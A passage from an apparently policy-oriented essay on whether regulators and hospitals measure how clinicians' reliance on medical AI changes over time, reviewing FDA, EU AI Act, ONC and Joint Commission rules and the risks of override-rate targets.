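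The objection that monitoring takes too much work is harder to answer. By the estimates in the previous section, detecting that fall could take about 5,600 cases per period if different clinicians worked in each. At ten minutes per case, expert review would take more than 900 hours, or about half a year's work. Using 281 planted errors instead would take clinicians about 47 hours of reading, plus the time to prepare the cases. Smaller hospitals may struggle even with that. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, a summary of work by the law professor Nicholson Price, notes that many lack the expertise and staff to test AI locally. If every hospital had to do the same monitoring, some might give up a useful system.

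The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) raises a similar concern, warning that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber's members include device manufacturers, who would bear some of the cost of stricter rules. But delay can harm patients too, so it makes sense to focus monitoring on systems whose errors are most dangerous when clinicians accept them.

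### What authorities ask for now

Current rules and guidance mostly concern the device. None of those in the table obliges anyone to measure how clinicians' reliance changes.

| Rule or guidance | Status | What it covers after approval or installation | Must anyone measure reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA request for comment, September 2025 | Questions to the public | Device performance, including how usage patterns affect it | No |
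| FDA discussion paper on generative AI, August 2026 | Ideas for discussion | Repeated device tests and reviews of sample outputs | No |
| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties starting in 2027 and 2028 | Logs, human oversight, and monitoring by hospitals and manufacturers | No, but overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias |
| US certification rule for health-record software | Condition of certification for developers | Export of users' responses to some decision support | No, and the export duty leaves out predictive AI |
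| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Voluntary | Local testing, monitoring and incident reports | No |

The FDA came closest to asking about reliance drift in its 2025 request. It acknowledged that current tests "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It listed user behaviour among the factors that can affect a system in practice, and in question 5a it asked how usage patterns and user interactions influence performance over time. The request emphasised continuous monitoring, whereas most earlier FDA guidance on real-world evidence had focused on one-time studies, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a law firm's commentary.

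The agency followed this on 18 August 2026 with a discussion paper about generative AI. Such systems accept open-ended questions, and the FDA acknowledges that there may therefore be too many possible inputs and outputs to test a representative sample before approval (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty at approval in return for stronger monitoring. This could include repeating the benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for a decline in performance.

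These checks measure the device, as does "shadow deployment", an option for testing a system before approval that works like the shadow mode in the Nairobi study. But the sample reviews could also measure reliance with little extra work. If reviewers checked a random sample of outputs and recorded whether the treating clinician had followed each one, they could estimate both the catch rate and the false override rate.

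One obstacle is that no single organisation has all the necessary data. The manufacturer knows what the AI recommended but often not what the clinician decided, while the hospital knows the decision but may not have stored the recommendation with it. The FDA regulates manufacturers and generally does not control how doctors practise, so it can't just order hospitals to test their staff. It has asked how to divide monitoring between manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others. On its web page for the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency leaves open whether it would need new legal powers.

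In August, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warned that formal policy could be months or years away. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA has since made draft guidance on generative AI a priority for its 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027. The agency also plans to finalise its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, in draft since January 2025. For now, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. These reports will reveal few cases of misplaced reliance, because often nobody realises that a clinician accepted a wrong recommendation.

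#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is more specific about human oversight. AI software counts as high-risk if it needs outside assessment under the EU's medical device rules, as most diagnostic software does. The manufacturer of high-risk software must make it log events automatically (Article 12) and design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output (Article 14).

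Hospitals must assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months (Article 26). The manufacturer must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use (Article 72).

These duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and moved the date to 2 August 2028. It also moved the date for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as the triage of emergency patients, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

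A hospital could meet its duty to train staff by teaching them about automation bias, without ever finding out whether they catch the AI's errors. The manufacturer, however, must show through its monitoring that the system still complies with the Act's requirements, which include human oversight, so a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that the oversight works. But no provision explicitly requires a catch rate or an override rate.

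The minimum period for keeping logs is also too short to reveal slow changes, such as the two-year fall in rejected embolism alerts. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not compare later results with the first year's unless it had saved the earlier results.

#### Health-record software

Many AI tools run inside electronic health record software. A US government office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies this software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Under ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), certified software must let selected staff export users' feedback on decision support. The export must include the intervention, the action taken, the user, any comment they made, the date and the location.

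This would be a useful start on an override log, but it doesn't cover most AI. Alabama HIMSS's *Healthcare Reform*, a summary from a health technology society, says the feedback duty applies to "evidence-based" support, such as a reminder built on a guideline, but not to predictive tools. A hospital might therefore be able to export how doctors responded to a vaccination reminder but not to an AI that predicts sepsis. The minimum export also omits much of the event record described earlier, including the model version and the reference standard. Developers only have to provide the function, so a hospital doesn't have to examine the data.

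ONC loosened the rule on 28 October 2026 with a final rule called HTI-5. From 28 December, developers no longer have to provide "source attributes", which describe how a tool was designed and tested, or meet the programme's requirements for managing the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that HTI-5 also ends annual review requirements for AI tools. Neither account lists the feedback export among the removals, so it probably remains, with the same gap for predictive AI.

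The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) notes that developers may still have duties under customer contracts, FDA rules and nondiscrimination law. A hospital that wants data on reliance will probably have to require it in the software purchase contract.

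#### Accreditation guidance

The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance advises hospitals to test tools locally, train staff, monitor performance after deployment, and report safety incidents without identifying those involved. It is voluntary, and its monitoring advice concerns how well the tool performs. It does not require hospitals to measure how much clinicians rely on the tool, so a hospital could follow the guidance without tracking overrides.

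### Certifying AI like a clinician

Instead of one-time approval, Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard propose that generative AI tools pass certification exams, work under expert supervision as medical residents do, and then go through retraining and recertification. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that they describe this as an oversight mechanism, not a regulatory scheme. The FDA could run it, or a new public-private board could certify tools and withdraw certificates. Patel and Blumenthal acknowledge that it would need extensive research, funding and organisations with the skills to train the tools.

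The FDA is considering a related "competency-based" approach for generative AI, which draws on how clinicians are evaluated and credentialed. It would combine benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical settings. The agency would assess the finished product that clinicians use, not the underlying model alone.

Repeated exams would help if the AI got worse, but they could miss a change in its users. Suppose an AI passes every year with 95% accuracy while the share of its errors that clinicians catch falls from 60% to 30%. In every 1,000 cases, it makes 50 errors, and the number clinicians accept rises from 20 to 35.

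To detect this, the certifier would have to test clinicians and the AI together. Supervised practice might be a good time to do so, because supervisors could record both whether the AI's advice was right and what clinicians did with it. The certifier would need to repeat the test later, when the clinicians were used to the system and no longer felt watched.

If the certifier tested each system once a year, a sudden change would go unnoticed for six months on average. Extra tests after updates or alarms from a monitoring chart would shorten the delay.

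### Relying on the individual clinician

Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's advisory committee on digital health, told Craven that ongoing recertification may be necessary. She also said it is unrealistic to expect overstretched clinicians to check every AI output for errors and bias. Price goes further and argues that the safety of medical AI shouldn't depend on clinicians.

In his account, regulators and hospitals both rely on clinicians to make the final check, but clinicians often lack the knowledge to recognise a faulty model and the time to look for one. Automation bias makes the check even less reliable, and tools that explain the AI's answer often don't help. Rushed, poorly funded hospitals are the least able to oversee the AI carefully and may also be the least able to test it in other ways.

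For now, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited oversight tasks, with training and continuing support. In the longer term, he wants developers to show that their systems work with minimal clinical oversight. Experts would check random samples of the output after approval.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives an example of why a clinician might accept advice she doubts. An endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she could be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right.

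The evidence in earlier sections supports part of Price's case, since clinicians in several experiments accepted at least half of the wrong advice. But clinicians can also be a safeguard. In the study of children's fractures, the radiologists were usually right when they contradicted the AI.

Removing clinicians would also replace some errors with others. In the earlier example with a 95% accurate AI, 6.75% of the team's decisions were wrong, compared with 5% for the AI alone. But without clinicians, all of the AI's errors would reach patients, instead of 40% of them. If the AI's errors are more harmful than the clinicians' false overrides, patients could be worse off even with fewer errors in total.

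US law exempts some decision-support software from FDA device regulation partly because clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. If clinicians gradually stopped doing so, the software could keep its exemption even though the safeguard had weakened. A regulator that relies on clinicians to catch errors therefore has good reason to measure whether they do. If measuring this is too expensive, Price's approach of requiring the AI to be safe with little oversight is more consistent.

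### Surveillance, liability and targets

Clinicians have reason to worry about records of their overrides. A manager could use them in promotion decisions, and a patient's lawyer could use them to show that a doctor dismissed a correct alert. The records could also protect a doctor who overrode the AI for good reasons, but only if they included those reasons.

Fear of blame can also change the behaviour the hospital is trying to measure. Suppose a clinician thinks that wrongly overriding an alert and wrongly accepting one are equally harmful to patients. She should override an alert whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. But if she expects nine times as much blame for a wrong override as for a wrong acceptance, she has an incentive to override only when she is more than 90% sure the alert is wrong, so she might accept one that she thinks has an 80% chance of being wrong.

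In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps many safety analyses out of lawsuits if hospitals prepare them for a recognised patient safety organisation and report them to it. The Act doesn't protect the original medical record, and full secrecy would be unfair to patients who need evidence of how they were harmed. Under the EU AI Act, AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers can itself be classed as high-risk, so a hospital that used AI to score its doctors' overrides could take on a second set of duties.

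Tracking the override rate becomes less reliable once the rate is a target, because people can change it without improving their decisions. Suppose the hospital in the earlier 2,000-case example told its clinicians to cut their initial override rate from 10.5% to 5%, and correct and false overrides fell by the same proportion. Clinicians would make about 57 correct overrides and 43 false ones, and wrong final decisions would rise from 170 to 186.

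Requiring a minimum override rate can also do harm. If an AI is wrong in 3% of cases and clinicians catch every error, they would have to reject 20 correct recommendations in every 1,000 cases to reach a 5% override rate.

Vendors could distort the figures too. Instead of improving its recommendations, a company that wanted to advertise a low override rate could require more clicks and a longer explanation from anyone who rejected them.

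A hospital can reduce these problems by using a change in the override rate only as a reason to review cases, with no rewards or penalties. If it needs a target, it should combine the catch rate with the false override rate, and measure both partly on random samples of ordinary work.
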